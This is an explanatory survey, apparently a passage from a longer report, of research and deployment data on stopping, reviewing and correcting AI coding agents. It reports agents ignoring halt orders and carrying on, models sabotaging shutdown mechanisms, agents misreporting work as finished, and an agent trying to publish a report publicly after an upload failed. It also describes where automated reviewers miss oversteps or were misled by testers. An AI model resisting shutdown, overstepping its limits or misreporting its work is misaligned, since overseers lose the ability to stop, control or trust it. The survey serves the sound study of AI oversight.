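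Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, found agents much less obedient. The agents were checking a server's disk space, memory and load, and received an order to halt after the first or second command. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of 40 runs. They issued about 2.5 more commands on average, which essentially finished the task, so the test can't show how long they would have continued on a longer one.

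In 20 of those runs, the order appeared in the output of the agent's last command, and no agent mentioned it. An agent has some reason to distrust an order there, because attackers hide instructions in such text. But in the other 20 runs, the order came as a message in the conversation, and every agent acknowledged it and finished the task anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the order in the command output, stopped in 16 of 20 runs.

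A stop that the surrounding software enforces doesn't depend on the model. Munirathinam had this software scan each tool result for the halt notice and end the loop as soon as one appeared. This worked in all 120 trials with six models, as expected, because the model never got another turn. When the same six models had to stop by themselves, they did so in 28 of 120 trials and carried out 195 further actions in total. Five of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most a quarter of their trials.

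*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Whatever text the model produces, an overseer can still halt the program around it by revoking the program's credentials, closing its account or cutting its connection.

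## What the records of deployed agents show

People who use agents every day approve or refuse individual actions, press a key to stop the agent, or let it finish and then complain. They rarely need to cut its connection. Companies that make coding agents record these choices, and some programmers publish their own records.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn starts with a user's message and ends when the agent stops.)

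Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance and seldom need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be better at judging when to interrupt.

The same figures could have less flattering explanations. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder tasks need more input. Their turns may also be longer. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a message from a user rated as a novice at the task led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. If turns lengthen this much as users gain experience, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions even as the rate per turn rises from 5% to 9%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the ratings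 measure knowledge of the task, not practice with the tool.

Some interruptions may replace refusals. Suppose an agent attempts ten bad actions in 100 turns. A new user refuses five at the approval prompt and interrupts the agent over four others. An experienced user sees no prompts and interrupts over eight. The experienced user interrupts twice as often but responds to one fewer bad action. They also respond later, often after the action has started, which matters most if the action can't be undone.

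Finally, the most experienced users may be unusual. The figures cover only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February ran about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised agents this way from the start.

Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many mistakes each group missed, but the records mostly contain mistakes that somebody acted on.

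### Why people stop agents and why agents stop themselves

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19% had no obvious connection to an error. In these, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements.

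Nobody knows how the interrupted runs would have ended, because no second copy of the agent continued after the user pressed Escape. Some agents that users stopped for being slow may have been one step from finishing. These records therefore can't be used to calculate a recovery rate or a disruption rate.

The effect of an interruption probably also depends on who makes it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 15% of those with expert users and 4% of those with novices. Novices also gave up more often. However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent rather than the reverse. Users whose corrections happened to work may therefore have been rated as more expert.

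Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers chose to publish, found a different pattern. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2%. Part of the difference may arise because *SWE-chat* appears to count only clarifying questions asked through a dedicated tool. The product has also changed. According to Anthropic's current documentation, most sessions now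 start in an automatic mode that encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the February finding may no longer describe the agent that people use.

Most human correction happens between turns. Users in *SWE-chat* pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. When they did interrupt, it was often just as the agent submitted a plan, which was its last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns but made up only 0.1% of all actions. When the agent presents a plan seems a good moment to look closely, since half of the decisive errors in the terminal runs described earlier came within the first seven steps.

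The sample is biased. About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool, and the sample lacks sessions whose work the user abandoned entirely.

### How much damage users complained about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent did. In 90.5% of these, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 episodes (0.07%) the damage was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted unsaved work.

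Eleven episodes amount to about one in 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a user who runs 750 sessions has roughly a one-in-three chance of such an accident. The estimate is rough because the model that labelled the episodes agreed with experts on severity only 64% of the time, and a few wrong labels would change a count of 11 considerably.

Irreversible actions are also rare outside Claude Code. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, Anthropic judged 0.8% to be irreversible, so an overseer who paused agents only for these would stop one call in 125.

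Tang and colleagues found that agents rarely fixed problems without being told. Only 1,504 episodes have a recorded resolution. In 91.5% of these, the agent made the repair after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. This is far below the 54.8% that Duan and colleagues found on desktop tasks, but Tang and colleagues' dataset includes an episode only if a developer complains, so it omits problems that an agent notices and fixes before anyone objects, such as a failed command. Agents still corrected themselves in 20% of resolved episodes that involved faulty commands or tool calls, which tend to produce an error message.

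The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 23%, it had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Both made up a larger share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, although complaints per turn declined. Waiting is unlikely to help with either, since an agent is unlikely to look for errors once it has judged the task finished.

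### From approving every action to automated review

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

At some point, 62% of users had also switched off permission checks or told the product not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. OpenAI had the same problem with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside the company allowed every command that begins with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

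Anthropic tested how closely people read permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid programmers. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the programmer chose. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a classifier that checks its riskier actions, judged the same commands.

| | Person refused | Person approved |
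|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the reviewer stopped 89%. Having a person check the commands as well would have helped very little, since people caught only 6 of the 116 that the reviewer missed.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. The change over time is better evidence of approval fatigue. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's refusal rate stayed the same. If the experimenters placed the dangerous prompt at random, tiredness or habit probably caused the decline.

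On 14 August 2026, automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended still start in manual mode, where the software refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it.

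### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

The review has two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026, based on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that overstepped an agent's instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

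| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the first stage alone. The first stage would be hard to use on its own because the product hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session. At its false alarm rate of 8.5%, false alarms would reach that limit in about 235 actions, compared with about 5,000 at the 0.4% rate with both stages. Using only the first stage might still be worth the extra false alarms for a small class of irreversible actions.

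With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not permitted it to overwrite the project's history.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps hostile text on web pages from reaching the reviewer. Including this material also made the reviewer worse at spotting when the agent oversteps. However, without it the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it wants to cancel.

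When a reviewer blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do. The agent proposed the leak while recovering from an error, so an overseer who waited because agents often solve their own problems would have let it publish the report.

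### What the safety figures leave open

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users still chose the mode themselves at the time, so those who chose automated review may have had different tasks.

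The comparison also depends on how many harmless sessions get flagged. Twenty-four harmful sessions are 2.4% of 1,000 flagged sessions but 6.3% of 381. If automated review leads the safety systems to flag more harmless sessions, perhaps because its blocks look suspicious, automated review will seem safer even if just as much harm occurs.

Figures from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, are similarly ambiguous. About 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic describes as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But the reviewer blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake, so false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 reviewed actions.

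Anthropic designed these comparisons and sells the product they favour. It did have Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI safety, attack the reviewer. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluator METR worked with the company's usage data. Outsiders can't get most such data without the company's help, so they can rarely check a figure like the 6.3%.

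Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This can be sound advice even though the paid testers did so badly, because someone who expects to make one important decision can give it more attention than they would give the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon.

### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's Codex reduces what needs review by running the agent in a sandbox, where it can edit project files and run local commands but can't reach the network. A reviewer, also a Codex agent, examines only requests to go beyond these limits.

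In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues follow 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay within the sandbox, and the reviewer examines the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way, and after the other three it stops to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

The next table compares the two products, using OpenAI's *Auto-review* for some details of Codex.

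| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer reads | User's messages, agent's tool calls | These, plus the agent's messages and tool results |
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Oversteps missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

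The miss rates don't show that Codex's reviewer is better, because one was measured on real cases and the other on artificial ones. The 0.9% also warrants caution, because it measures how often the reviewer disagreed with users who had approved an action, and some of the approved actions may have deserved a block.

When Codex reaches its limit on denials, it ends the turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one more attempt, but OpenAI's reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

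The sandbox reduces the number of reviews, but the reviewer never sees what happens inside it. An agent can spoil an unsaved draft in the project folder without asking anyone. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

### Corrections without a pause

Automated review mainly checks for harm, so it may never block an agent that ignores instructions or repeats a useless command. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that corrects such agents while they work. The researchers first used language models to look for misbehaviour in about 43,000 runs by the company's coding agents.

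| Misbehaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeated failures in using tools | 14.0% |
| Changes that nobody requested | 6.6% |
| Loops | 5.2% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

Newer models don't improve on everything at once. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of runs against 18.7%) but got into loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

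Wink reads the record every few steps while the agent keeps working. If it finds a problem, it adds a correction to the agent's context as soon as the correction is ready. The user doesn't see the correction. In one run, a user asked for a code review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code itself instead. Wink pointed out the instruction, and the agent then used the tool and finished the task.

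Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 90.9% of 5,194 runs with one correction and 79.1% of 5,360 runs with several. A language model judged recovery from the 15 steps after a correction, counting one if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress. In a manual check, about 86% of the recoveries it counted were real. If that rate holds for the runs with one correction, agents recovered in at least 78% of them.

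These rates don't show how many agents would have recovered anyway. In the paired test of Sentry, the overseer that sends agents advice, a third recovered without help. Comparing agents corrected once with those corrected several times also favours the first group, because an agent that recovers at once is less likely to need another correction.

Two live tests did include a comparison. In the first, Wink found misbehaviour in 18.6% of checks on runs where it sent no corrections, and in 15.1% on runs where it did. The effect is much smaller than the recovery rates suggest, partly because a correction can't prevent the first mistake. The statistical test seems to treat every check as independent, although runs averaged more than five checks each, so the result is less certain than reported.

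In the second test, Meta switched Wink on for half of its traffic for 15 days. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often. The test covered all runs, including those that never needed a correction, so the effect was probably larger on the runs that did. But Nanda and colleagues don't report whether more tasks succeeded, so engineers may have intervened less because the agent worked better or because its mistakes were harder to see.

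The most common reason agents failed to recover was that they ignored the correction (37% of the cases examined). Some corrections came after the agent had already fixed the problem. Others led the agent to end its turn and ask the user, which was sometimes justified but added to the user's work. Ji and colleagues' version of Wink did considerable harm with only seven messages, so Meta's results may not apply to other agents.
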